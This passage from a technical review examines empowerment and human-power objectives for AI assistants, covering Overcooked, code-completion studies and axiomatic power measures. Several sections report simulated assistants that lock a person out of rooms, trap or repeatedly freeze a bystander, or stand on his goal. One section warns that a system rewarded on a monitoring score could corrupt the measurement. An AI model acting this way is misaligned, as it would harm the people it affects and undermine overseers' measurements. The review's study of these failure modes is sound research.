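where $a^H_t$ is the person's action at step $t$ and $s^+$ is a state that the program picks at random from her future. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that state is about ten steps ahead on average. The sum matters because the assistant should also prepare for influence that the person will have later. When Myers and colleagues had the assistant consider only the present step, it did far worse.

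They estimated this information much as EELMA does with text, except that their networks also received the assistant's action. The assistant's reward is the difference between the networks' scores with and without the person's action. If putting an onion in a pot doubles the chance that soup will be ready later, the reward is 1 bit when the soup is ready. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to make such differences large.

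Myers and colleagues first tested their method on Du and colleagues' grid with more blocks. With two blocks, both methods ended up about equally good, though the older one learned faster. With five, seven or ten blocks, the new method did much better, and the older one did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

They then used *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The "human" cook was a program that had learned by imitating recorded play. The table gives average scores in three kitchens.

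| Assistant | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Inferred the cook's reward | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
| Assistance via Empowerment | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Acted at random | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in every kitchen, but the earlier methods are weak competitors because neither clearly beat random action in any of them. The new method scored between 21% and 40% higher than random action. In one example, the assistant followed the cook's lead, waiting for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot before adding one itself. Another pot was nearly full, and filling that one might have produced a meal sooner.

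Myers and colleagues also proved a connection between effective empowerment and reward. They assumed that the person is more likely to choose an action the more reward it leads to, and that she and the assistant can reach any state from any other. They also assumed that her goals are drawn from a uniform distribution over possible rewards. For a sufficiently long horizon,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

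where $\mathcal{E}$ is the sum that the assistant maximises, $J$ is the person's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, $\beta$ measures how consistently she chooses the better action, and $e$ is about 2.72.

The theorem gives a minimum for average reward. If $\beta$ equals $e$, an effective empowerment of 0.25 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5, and 0.36 guarantees at least 0.6. But a person with an effective empowerment of 0.25 might already have an average reward of 0.9. An assistant could then raise her effective empowerment to 0.36 while her average reward fell to 0.6, without contradicting the theorem. The guarantee also concerns an average over all possible goals, so it may not hold for the particular goals of the person in the kitchen.

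### Where a coding assistant should stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often start with useful code but continue until they have written the wrong function, which the programmer then has to fix. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the obvious code and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

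The training data consists of finished programs. For each one, the method picks a random point and treats everything before it as what the programmer has typed so far. A language model then reads the text that really came next and computes how likely each token was. It doesn't see the problem that the program was meant to solve. The method keeps the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold:

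$$i^* = \max\{\,i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta\,\}$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text so far, $\ell_{n+1:n+i}$ is the next $i$ tokens, $\hat{\pi}$ is the model's probability for them, and $\eta$ sets the threshold at $2^{-\eta}$.

Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60. The first four together have a probability of 0.89, and all five have a probability of 0.54. With $\eta = 0.32$, the threshold is about 0.8, so the method keeps the first four tokens. It then trains the assistant to produce those four after the earlier text and stop. After training, the assistant no longer needs the threshold, because it has learned where predictable stretches usually end. It stops there, and the programmer takes over.

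A token's effective empowerment can't exceed its entropy. When the programmer's next text is easy to predict, typing it herself gives her little influence over the program, so the assistant should write it and leave the rest to her. Ellis and colleagues estimate the entropy from a single token, the one that appears in the finished program, and call this a rough approximation. They don't measure how much influence the programmer has after a suggestion.

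It also treats unpredictable choices as the important ones, which they may not be. A model may be unable to predict whether a programmer will name a variable "count" or "total", so the assistant stops for a trivial decision. The model may also be almost certain that she will sort a list in ascending order when she needs it descending, and the assistant then makes an important decision for her.

### Eighteen programmers

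Ellis and colleagues tested Empower on 18 people, each of whom worked on one of two small programming problems. Participants worked alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes each with Empower and a comparison assistant, in random order. Neither they nor the researcher knew which assistant was which. Both assistants used the same 8-billion-parameter model. The comparison assistant had no extra training and could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time.

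When asked which assistant they would most enjoy using, 14 of 18 participants (78%) chose Empower. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test gives about 0.03, so the preference is still unlikely to be due to chance. Participants rated Empower's suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, which could easily be due to chance.

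People accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's, so the reported 31% increase is a difference of less than two percentage points. Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333. On average, people accepted fewer of Empower's suggestions, about 17 compared with about 21, but were interrupted less for each one they used.

Participants later deleted 26% fewer characters per accepted suggestion from Empower than from the other assistant (an average of 9.56 versus 12.91), but Empower's suggestions were also 47% shorter on average. The study shows that people liked the more restrained assistant, but not whether Empower's rule for stopping is better than another way of making fewer, shorter suggestions.

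Empower trains the model without human ratings, but people's preferences also helped decide how much the assistant leaves to them. The researchers chose $\eta = 4$ for this study because people in a pilot tended to prefer it. That lowers the threshold from 80% to about 6%, so the assistant learns to keep writing far past the point where a strict rule would stop.

### Simulated programmers

To compare more versions, Ellis and colleagues had a larger language model play the programmer. It accepted or rejected each suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own. They used 554 problems from LiveCodeBench and counted a solution as successful only if it passed every test. The table compares Empower with an assistant trained to write the next 20 tokens from any point in the program, and with the best of the alternatives they tried.

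| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Trained on 20 tokens | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% |

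Empower had the highest success rate in all six comparisons, though its lead in the first row is about the size of the statistical error. The abstract of the 2025 version reports an average improvement of 192% over an assistant trained by imitation. Against the assistant trained on 20 tokens, the improvements range from 31% to 191% and average about 107%. Against the best alternative, they range from 10% to 151%. The abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* published by the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 keeps the 78% and 31% from the user study but omits the 192%.

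These results show how the assistants compare, but not whether any of them helped. Ellis and colleagues give no score for the simulated programmers working alone, and both programmers were much larger models than their assistants. Empower also treats the programs it learns from as examples of what a person would write, but in these experiments language models wrote them.

Acceptance was a poor guide to usefulness. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, untrained assistants limited to ten tokens had more of their suggestions accepted than Empower did, but led to fewer correct programs. Ellis and colleagues therefore also used a score that falls as the programmer has to read and write more. A correct program scores $0.999^{0.1R + 0.5W}$, where $R$ is the number of tokens read and $W$ the number written. For example, a correct program that required reading 1,000 tokens and writing 400 scores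 0.74. Empower also did best on this score.

### One user and a short task

Each of these assistants served one person or one simulated agent at a time. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that such tests leave out bystanders, who may lose influence when the user gains it.

The tasks were also too short to show what happens to a person's own abilities. The longest single session with an assistant in Ellis and colleagues' study lasted 15 minutes. Du and colleagues distinguish a robot that clears a blocked hallway from one that carries the person down it. Over a year, help that looks like the first kind may become more like the second. A programmer whose assistant writes every routine loop saves time each day but may slowly get worse at writing loops, which would leave her with less control than before whenever the assistant was unavailable. To detect this, researchers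 would have to take the assistant away and measure what she could still do.

Experimenters scored the assistants mostly by success at a goal they themselves had chosen, such as landing between the flags or passing the tests, and sometimes by asking people what they preferred. These are reasonable measures of help, but they don't show whether the person's empowerment rose, or whether that was why she did better. The copilot may have helped because a steady craft is easier to land, and people may have preferred Empower because it interrupted them less. A more direct test would measure people's influence with and without the assistant, then check whether those who gained the most influence also got more of what they wanted.

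## Why more influence need not mean getting what one wants

A person can gain influence over her surroundings without getting more of what she wants if the influence is over things she doesn't care about. Economists ran into this problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice, and their debate shows what a measure like empowerment leaves out.

### Counting options

Economists traditionally judge a choice by what the person ends up with. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a graduate who most wants to be a civil engineer. On this view, she is equally well off whether engineering is the only career open to her or one of many. Yet many people think the other careers matter even if she never takes them. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, points out that Aristotle discussed freedom of choice as central to a good life.

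Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms together imply that one set of options offers more freedom than another exactly when it contains more options. The first axiom says that all sets with a single option offer equal freedom, because none of them offers a choice. The second says that two options offer more freedom than either alone. The third says that adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

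Suppose one town has a train and a bus, and another has hire cars and bicycles. The train alone offers as much freedom as the car alone, so train and bus offer as much as car and bus. The bus alone offers as much as the bicycle alone, so car and bus offer as much as car and bicycle. The two towns therefore offer equal freedom. Repeating such steps shows that all sets of options of the same size offer equal freedom, and that every larger set offers more than every smaller one. Anyone who accepts the axioms has to rank sets by counting their options, a rule that Pattanaik and Xu themselves call naive.

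In a predictable world, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results it can bring about and tell apart.

Amartya Sen objects that the worth of the options matters too. Counting options gives Jill more freedom if she can choose among three jobs she would hate than if she can choose between two she would love. Sen's own concept, capability, covers the freedom to live in ways that people "value and have reason to value", as Foster reports. Anyone who agrees with Sen will probably reject the axiom about single options, since being able to take only the job one wants seems better than being able to take only a job one dreads. The count also depends on how finely one divides the options, since a red bus and a blue bus count as two only if one separates them by color.

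The opposite approach judges a set only by its best option, which makes Jill's other careers worthless again. Foster also describes a compromise for a person who isn't yet sure what she will want, which values extra options only to the extent that she might want them. Suppose Jill is equally likely to end up preferring engineering or teaching. The career she prefers will be worth 10 to her, the other 4, and three further jobs 1 each. If only engineering is open to her, she can expect 7. Adding teaching raises this to 10, while adding the three other jobs instead leaves it at 7.

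The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed averaging over possible preferences in this way. Foster notes that when every possible preference is equally likely, Arrow's method can give the same ranking as counting the options. For instance, if each of ten careers is equally likely to be Jill's favourite, any set of three has a 30% chance of containing it. Counting is therefore less neutral about values than it looks, because it suits a person who is equally likely to want any of the results, which is rarely true of people.

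### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build on Sen's approach. Their measure uses a list of goals that a person might have, but the assistant doesn't need to know which of them she actually has. For each candidate goal $g$, it asks how likely she would be to attain the goal if she pursued it. This capability is

$$C(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ already holds in state } s \\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(s',g)\big] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

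where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If the situation ends without the goal, the capability is 0. Even a goal that she is certain to attain has a lower capability the longer it takes.

Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. A person who is certain to attain whichever of four goals she pursues has 2 bits of power. With $\zeta = 2$, a person whose capabilities for the four goals are 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0 has $\log_2 2.06$, or 1.04 bits, about as much as someone certain to attain whichever of two goals she pursues.

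Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. Relabelling a person's goals or adding one she cannot attain must not change her power. Delaying all her goals equally must not change which of two situations gives her more power. When two parts of her life don't affect each other, her total power must be the sum of her power in each.

Another axiom ranks reliable control above unreliable control, which is why the exponent has to exceed 1. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), compares a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can only choose between two coin tosses. The first has 1 bit of power. The second has a capability of ½ for each of four outcomes. With an exponent of 2, the squared capabilities add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, which gives her 0 bits of power. With an exponent of 1, both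 people would have 1 bit.

Favoring reliability can leave a person worse off. Suppose she has a 60% chance of attaining one goal if she pursues it and a 40% chance of attaining another. An assistant could raise her power by changing these chances to 90% and 10%, because the sum of their squares rises from 0.52 to 0.82. If her actual goal is the second, her chance of attaining it falls from 40% to 10%.

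### People who make mistakes

Capability depends on how the person would actually behave, including her mistakes, whereas empowerment depends on the best that any behaviour could achieve. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore has no reason to stop adding options.

Heitzig and Potham consider a person choosing from a menu on which each option attains a different goal. Suppose she is 11 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other given option. From a menu of two, she picks correctly 92% of the time, and her power is 0.75 bits. From ten, she picks correctly 55% of the time, but the wider choice raises her power to 1.60 bits. From a hundred, she picks correctly 10% of the time, and her power is 0 bits, the same as if she had no choice. Her empowerment keeps rising with the size of the menu, from 1 bit to 3.32 and then 6.64. An assistant that maximised her power would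 offer her ten options.

The same reasoning can give an assistant grounds for checking its instructions. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and each step of delay discounts her goal by 1%. If the assistant obeys at once, her capability for the goal is 0.89. If it first asks her to confirm, and starts again when she doesn't, her capability rises to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly. According to Heitzig and Potham, an assistant that maximised empowerment would see no benefit in asking.

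### From attaining goals to having influence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connected individual power with empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation. This is the information that a person's goal $G$ gives about $\xi$, the sequence of states that follows when she pursues it:

$$I(G;\xi \mid s) = H(G \mid s) - H(G \mid \xi, s)$$

Because mutual information is symmetric, this is also how much an observer can learn about her goal from seeing what happens. With $N$ equally likely goals, it can't exceed $\log_2 N$ bits, and it may be much lower. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about which goal she has.

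Their main theorem puts the quantities in order:

$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}(s)$$

The right-hand term is empowerment in its closed-loop form, which lets the person respond to events. The term beside it is the directed information from her actions to the states that follow, given how she actually behaves. This can't exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over all ways of behaving, including hers. The next term, goal revelation, can't exceed the directed information, because her goal affects the world only through her actions.

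The quantity on the left, $B(s)$, is a minimum for goal revelation that depends on individual power. Suppose an observer guesses her goal by noting which goal she attained. If she usually attains the goal she pursues, the guess is usually right, so what happens must reveal a lot about her goal. If no outcome satisfies two goals at once, the guess is wrong at most a fraction $\epsilon = 1 - 2^{W(s)}/N$ of the time. A standard result called Fano's inequality then gives

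$$B(s) = \log_2 N - h(\epsilon) - \epsilon \log_2 (N-1)$$

where $h(\epsilon)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability $\epsilon$. An observer who has made a guess may still wonder whether it is wrong, which accounts for $h(\epsilon)$, and if so, which of the other $N-1$ goals is right, which accounts for the last term. When $\epsilon$ is no better than random guessing would give, $B(s)$ is 0.

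All four quantities are equal on the slippery floor from the earlier grid world, where an agent reaches the cell it intends 80% of the time. Suppose a person there wants to be in one of the five cells after her next step. With no discounting and an exponent of 1, which the theorem allows, her power is $\log_2(5 \times 0.8)$, or 2 bits. Here $\epsilon$ is 0.2, and $B$ and her empowerment are both 1.20 bits, so the two quantities between them must also be 1.20 bits. Her power is higher than her empowerment, so the chain has to start from $B$ rather than from power.

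The theorem guarantees that a person who can attain her goals also has influence, but the reverse doesn't always hold, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show with two examples. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's language model, carried out the derivations and wrote the code under the direction of one of them, but anyone can check the two examples by hand.

### Seven useless switches

In one example, a person wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. A nearby panel has seven switches that are irrelevant to all of her goals. The assistant can either open the rooms and disable the panel, or lock the rooms and enable the panel.

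If the panel works, she can flip any one of the seven switches at each step or leave them all alone. Those eight options give her 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories over three steps, so her empowerment is 9 bits. If the rooms are open instead, she can enter any of the four at the first, second or third step and stay there, or never enter one. That gives her 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, so her empowerment is 3.70 bits.

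| What the assistant does | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Capability for each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enables the switches and locks the rooms | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Opens the rooms and disables the switches | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

An assistant that maximised her empowerment would therefore lock her out of every room she might want to enter. Adding switches or steps would widen the gap without limit. She could use the switches to signal which room she wanted, but the assistant would still keep the doors locked.

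The example is artificial because it forces the assistant to choose between opening the rooms and enabling the switches. If it could do both, it would. But real assistants also have to choose, because their time and money are limited, and most of what a person could influence in a house or on a computer doesn't interest her.

An assistant that maximised effective empowerment, as Myers and colleagues' method does, would do better here. If the rooms are locked and the person keeps trying the door she wants, she affects nothing, so her effective empowerment is zero. If the rooms are open, it is 2 bits, averaged over her possible goals, so the assistant would open them. However, if the assistant expected her to pass the time by flipping switches at random whenever the rooms were locked, her effective empowerment with the rooms locked would be 9 bits, and the assistant would lock them.

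### Two swapped buttons

Goal revelation can also be high when a person never gets what she wants. Suppose her remote control has one button that raises the blinds and another that starts the kettle. Each works 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. If she is equally likely to want either result, goal revelation is 0.9 bits, because an observer learns her goal whenever a button works.

Now suppose someone swaps the wires, and she keeps pressing the same buttons. When she wants tea, the blinds go up. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer what she wanted, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. Her empowerment also stays at 0.9 bits, since her buttons produce the same two results as reliably as before. But her capability for each goal falls from 0.9 to 0, and $B$ falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

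Effective empowerment can't detect this swap, and neither can any other measure that ignores which goal belongs with which result. The robot that always does the chore listed after the one its owner names has the same fault. Ignoring the pairing is harmless in skill discovery, where an agent invents its own skills and can number them in any order, but it matters when the goals are a person's.

Most people would learn to press the other button after a few tries, but the example holds her behaviour fixed. The problem is more serious when she can't practise, such as when she gives an assistant a single instruction about selling her house. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, Siddharth Reddy and colleagues had already noticed that shuffling the keys of an assistive interface doesn't change how much information passes from commands to results. They correct for this by adding a term that relies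 on people giving noisier commands when an interface is confusing. Measuring capability doesn't require that assumption, because it means checking whether the person attains the goal she pursued.

### How often the measures agree

To compare the measures in less contrived situations, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state the person had eight actions, which led to five outcomes with random probabilities. Any outcome could be her goal, and she always chose the action most likely to achieve it.

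The order that the theorem predicts held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 and $B$ was 0.274. The five goals had 2.32 bits of entropy, so most of the information about her goal stayed hidden, mainly because the results were noisy. In about a third of the states, two goals called for the same action, but this hid only 0.14 bits on average.

The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of environments. The state with the highest goal revelation also had the highest $B$ in 41.8%. Two states picked at random from 50 would match only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they liken it to a coin flip. Near misses were also common. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation had more empowerment than about 98% of the states in its environment. Agreement was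 weaker in environments with more actions and outcomes.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues caution that this setting favours agreement. There were no useless switches, because every outcome was something the person might want. There were also no swapped buttons, because every action led where she expected, apart from chance. Adding either could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. The simulation therefore can't show how often empowerment would mislead an assistant in a real home or office. That would depend on how much of what a person can influence there matters to her.

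### Someone has to choose the goals

Individual power leads to the right choice in both examples, but only because somebody has listed the goals. If the list in the first example also included turning on each of the seven switches, the person could attain seven goals with the working panel (2.81 bits of power) but only four with the open rooms (2 bits), so the assistant would lock the rooms again.

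Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can distort the measure if it divides some goals more finely than others. If it had eight entries for the colour of a kitchen wall and one for recovering from an illness, an assistant would favour the choice of colour over the recovery. They suggest deriving the list from the assistant's model of the world instead of choosing it, most simply by treating every possible state as a goal. That brings back the original difficulty, because without discounting, the person at the panel could reach 64 arrangements of the switches in three steps, or 6 bits, while open rooms would let her reach five states, or 2.32 bits.

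A better source might be language models' general knowledge of human goals. Heitzig and Potham think this could supply a list of goals without collecting data about any individual. That hope seems reasonable, since it is much easier to know that people often want tea and seldom care about the state of a disconnected switch than to know what one woman wants this morning. But somebody still has to decide how finely to divide the goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an assistant maximising individual power could exploit the choice of list.

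The measure also needs a model of how a person would pursue each goal, including goals she has never had. Errors in this model can leave her with less power. In the menu example, the assistant might believe that she is 101 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one, when the true figure is 11. It would then offer her 100 options instead of ten and calculate her power as 4.67 bits, when it is really zero. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could lead an assistant to "wishful thinking" of this kind, especially about human behaviour.

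Some of the model's assumptions may be deliberately inaccurate. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham have the assistant assume that people expect the worst from any action it hasn't publicly ruled out. They say they chose this assumption to give the assistant a reason to make binding promises, not because it is realistic. That may be good design, but it means the power the assistant calculates is no longer simply an estimate of what people can do.

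A designer could also weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and let the assistant update the weights as it watches her. Heitzig and Potham describe this as a middle ground between empowering a person and helping her with an inferred goal. The weights can range from equal for every goal on the list to the other extreme, where the assistant puts all the weight on one goal and helps her attain it. It may then block what she really wants if it has guessed wrong.

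For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check that needs only two statistics from records of past interactions. One is $\bar{P}$, how often users attained the goal they were pursuing. The other is $\bar{K}$, the average number of goals on the list that each interaction satisfied, whether or not anyone wanted them. Goal revelation is then at least

$$\bar{P}\log_2\frac{\bar{P}}{\bar{K}/N} + (1-\bar{P})\log_2\frac{1-\bar{P}}{1-\bar{K}/N}$$

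Suppose users attain their goals 80% of the time and each interaction satisfies two goals out of ten. Users would then succeed 20% of the time by chance, and the formula gives 1.2 bits. A fall in this figure over several months could be an early sign that users are losing control.

The formula has to be read alongside the success rate, because it also gives a positive 0.32 bits when users never attain their goals but each interaction satisfies two other goals. Computing $\bar{P}$ also requires a record of what each user was trying to do, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the check only for monitoring, since rewarding a system for a high score would give it an incentive to corrupt the measurement.

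## Empowering several people at once

Anna and Ben have rooms on opposite sides of a hallway, and a single sliding panel always blocks one of their two doors. While it blocks Anna's, Ben can stay in or go out, so he has 1 bit of empowerment and she has none. An assistant that maximises Anna's empowerment will slide the panel to Ben's door. Anna gains 1 bit and Ben loses 1 bit, but the calculation doesn't include his loss because it treats him only as part of Anna's surroundings.

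Using individual power instead would not help, because it also describes one person at a time. Adding the two people's empowerment together would not help either, because the total is 1 bit wherever the panel stands. The number of bits doesn't determine who should get out first. If Anna is a nurse on call and Ben wants a walk, most people would let Anna out first, but if both want a walk, the two might take turns.

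### A bystander's loss

Claire Yang and colleagues studied such conflicts in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They call the person the assistant serves the "user" and someone else in the same surroundings a "bystander". In one example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for her colleagues to arrange their own work.

To measure the bystander's loss, they compare a trained assistant $\pi$ with a reference assistant $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that acts at random:

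$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi)$$

Here $J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over the run with later steps discounted. If the total is 30 bits with the random assistant and 24 with the trained one, the loss is 6 bits.

Yang and colleagues prove that the bystander loses empowerment overall if the assistant takes enough actions that help the user but harm the bystander. For example, if it takes ten more such actions than the random assistant would, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.5 bits, the bystander ends up worse off unless the assistant's other effects restore at least 5 bits. The result follows almost directly from adding up gains and losses, but it shows that the loss depends on the assistant's choices as well as on the surroundings.

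Their test worlds were five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each took the shortest path to a goal cell, earned 1 point on arrival and then got a new goal elsewhere. The researchers used 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. At each level, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment over three steps and another to infer the user's goal and serve it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

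| What the assistant could do | Maximised the user's empowerment | Served the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box at any time | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only at the two highest levels of ability. Yang and colleagues conclude that disempowerment depends on the assistant's objective, and the 96% figure supports this. The other figures are harder to interpret because they show how often bystanders were disempowered, not by how much, and any loss counts, however small. An assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander could therefore score up to about 50% by chance.

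A random assistant also differs from one that does nothing, because it sometimes freezes the bystander for no reason when freezing is possible. A trained assistant that never does this looks good by comparison, which may partly explain the 27%.

The researchers' estimate of empowerment also differs from their definition. They try each of a person's possible first moves, have everyone, including the assistant, move at random afterwards, and measure how much the first move reveals about where the person ends up. The estimate can detect boxes left in the bystander's way, but may miss an assistant that would step in front of him whenever he moved.

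In the layouts with the largest losses, the bystander lost influence in several ways. When the assistant could only push boxes, it moved them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. When it could also pull boxes, it built a narrow gap and stood in it. When it could move any box, it left the bystander shut in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there.

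The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when he tried to move near the user. It did this mainly when serving the user's inferred goal, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated his movements as interference. They think the empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to freeze him because its calculations already assumed that he moved at random. This explanation is a guess, and it doesn't fit well with the 2013 two-disc experiment, in which a neighbour's random turns lowered an agent's empowerment.

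An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 other layouts, where people had to pick up a key before their goals counted. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned significantly more reward and the user significantly less.

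The researchers gave both people equal weight but acknowledged that there is no correct answer about whom to put first. The joint objective also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which becomes less realistic with more bystanders.

### Adding up people's power

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham proposed an objective for whole populations, and their 2026 paper derives a similar one from axioms. It combines the individual power $W_h$ of every person $h$ at one moment:

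$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi W_h}$$

Each person contributes a penalty that shrinks as her power grows. If $\xi$ (xi) is 1, a person with 0 bits of power contributes 1, a person with 1 bit contributes ½, and a person with 2 bits contributes ¼. An extra bit therefore reduces the penalty most when it goes to someone with the least power.

The axioms require that everyone count equally and that more power for one person be an improvement if nobody else loses any. The choice between two situations must not depend on people whose power is the same in both, or on an equal delay to everybody's goals. Adding a person with unlimited power must change nothing. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must be an improvement, provided the stronger one doesn't become the weaker. If only one person exists, her power in unrelated parts of life must add up. Together, these axioms determine the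 formula except for the value of $\xi$.

Some of these axioms are technical, but counting everyone equally and favouring the weaker person are moral positions. Without the axioms that favour the weaker person, the remaining ones would also allow an assistant to add up people's bits or their numbers of options. The table applies three rules to two people who have a total of 4 bits.

| Rule | 2 bits each | 3 bits and 1 bit | 4 bits and 0 bits |
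|---|---|---|---|
| Add the bits | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Add the options | 8 | 10 | 17 |
| Heitzig and Potham's formula, $\xi = 1$ | 1.00 | 0.68 | −0.09 |

An assistant that added the bits would be indifferent to how the two people shared them. One that added the options would give all the power to one person, and one that used Heitzig and Potham's formula would divide it equally. All three rules use the same measure of individual power, so the preference for equality can't come from that measure.

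With that preference, the objective can resolve the conflict in the hallway. Individual power includes later opportunities, so if the assistant moves the panel every day, the person who waits until tomorrow still has about 0.99 bits. The two penalties then add up to about 1, compared with 1.5 if the panel blocks Ben's door permanently.

Heitzig and Potham penalise inequality because they mainly worry that AI will leave people powerless, and they don't want it to concentrate power in a few hands. They particularly want to protect a person's last choice. If two people have 1 bit each and $\xi$ is 1, the assistant can't make up for reducing one of them to 0 bits, however much it gives the other. Losses are easier to offset when people have many options. Giving two more options to someone with 100 would make up for taking one from somebody else with 100. If the person who gains already has 200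 options, she must gain at least five to make up for the same loss.

The penalty protects a person's last choice less as the population grows. Taking away one person's last choice adds ½ to the total penalty. If doing so lets three other people go from two options to four, their combined penalty falls by ¾, so the assistant would approve. If a thousand others had 1 bit each, a gain of 0.0015 bits per person would be enough to outweigh the loss. A higher $\xi$ gives more protection, but it would have to be about 33 to protect one person's last choice against gains to eight billion others. At that value, the assistant would give weight to almost nobody except the people with the least power.

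### Time and risk

The assistant also has to compare power now with power later. In the simplest version of the objective, it tries to keep this total penalty low:

$$V(s) = 2^{-\eta P(s)} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $s'$ is the next state, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the assistant avoids periods of low power. If $\eta$ is 1 and there is no discounting, two years with $P$ at 2 bits give a penalty of 0.5, while a year at 1 bit and a year at 3 bits give 0.625. The assistant therefore prefers steady power, and for the same reason it prefers a guaranteed 2 bits to a coin toss between 1 and 3.

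Heitzig and Potham also chose to make the assistant averse to uneven power and to risk. The relevant axioms would have allowed it to be indifferent to both, or even to favour them. Another axiom requires earlier power to count for more than later power.

Combining power across people first and then over time ignores whether people take turns having more of it. Suppose that in every decade one of two people has 3 bits of power and the other has 1 bit. The total penalty is the same whether they swap places every ten years or the same person always has more, because $P$ doesn't depend on who has the power. Many people would think it fairer to take turns. An appendix to the 2026 paper describes the reverse order, which first combines each person's power over her lifetime and can favour taking turns. Heitzig and Potham chose to combine people first mostly for practical reasons.

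The assistant chooses actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, because the measure probably leaves out some aspects of power and fully maximising it might damage them. In the 2025 simulation, an action that gave 1 bit more long-term power than another was 32 times as likely to be chosen.

### What such an assistant would do

Heitzig and Potham expect this assistant to follow instructions even though it never learns what anyone wants. People can use its behaviour only if they can predict it. Suppose it offers a person four buttons, each making it do a different chore. Without labels, she gets the chore she wants one time in four, and her power is −2 bits. If the assistant labels the buttons and keeps to the labels, she always gets the chore she wants, and her power rises to 2 bits. The assistant therefore has a reason to commit to what each button does, and spoken commands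 could work the same way.

The same reasoning leads the agent to ask for confirmation, as in the earlier example, where a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time. With the same discounting, it would check twice if she were wrong 30% of the time, but only once at 48%, because she would too often reject a correct command by mistake. Heitzig and Potham also expect it to hesitate before irreversible actions, since waiting lets her change her mind. It eventually obeys, because otherwise she could not attain her goal.

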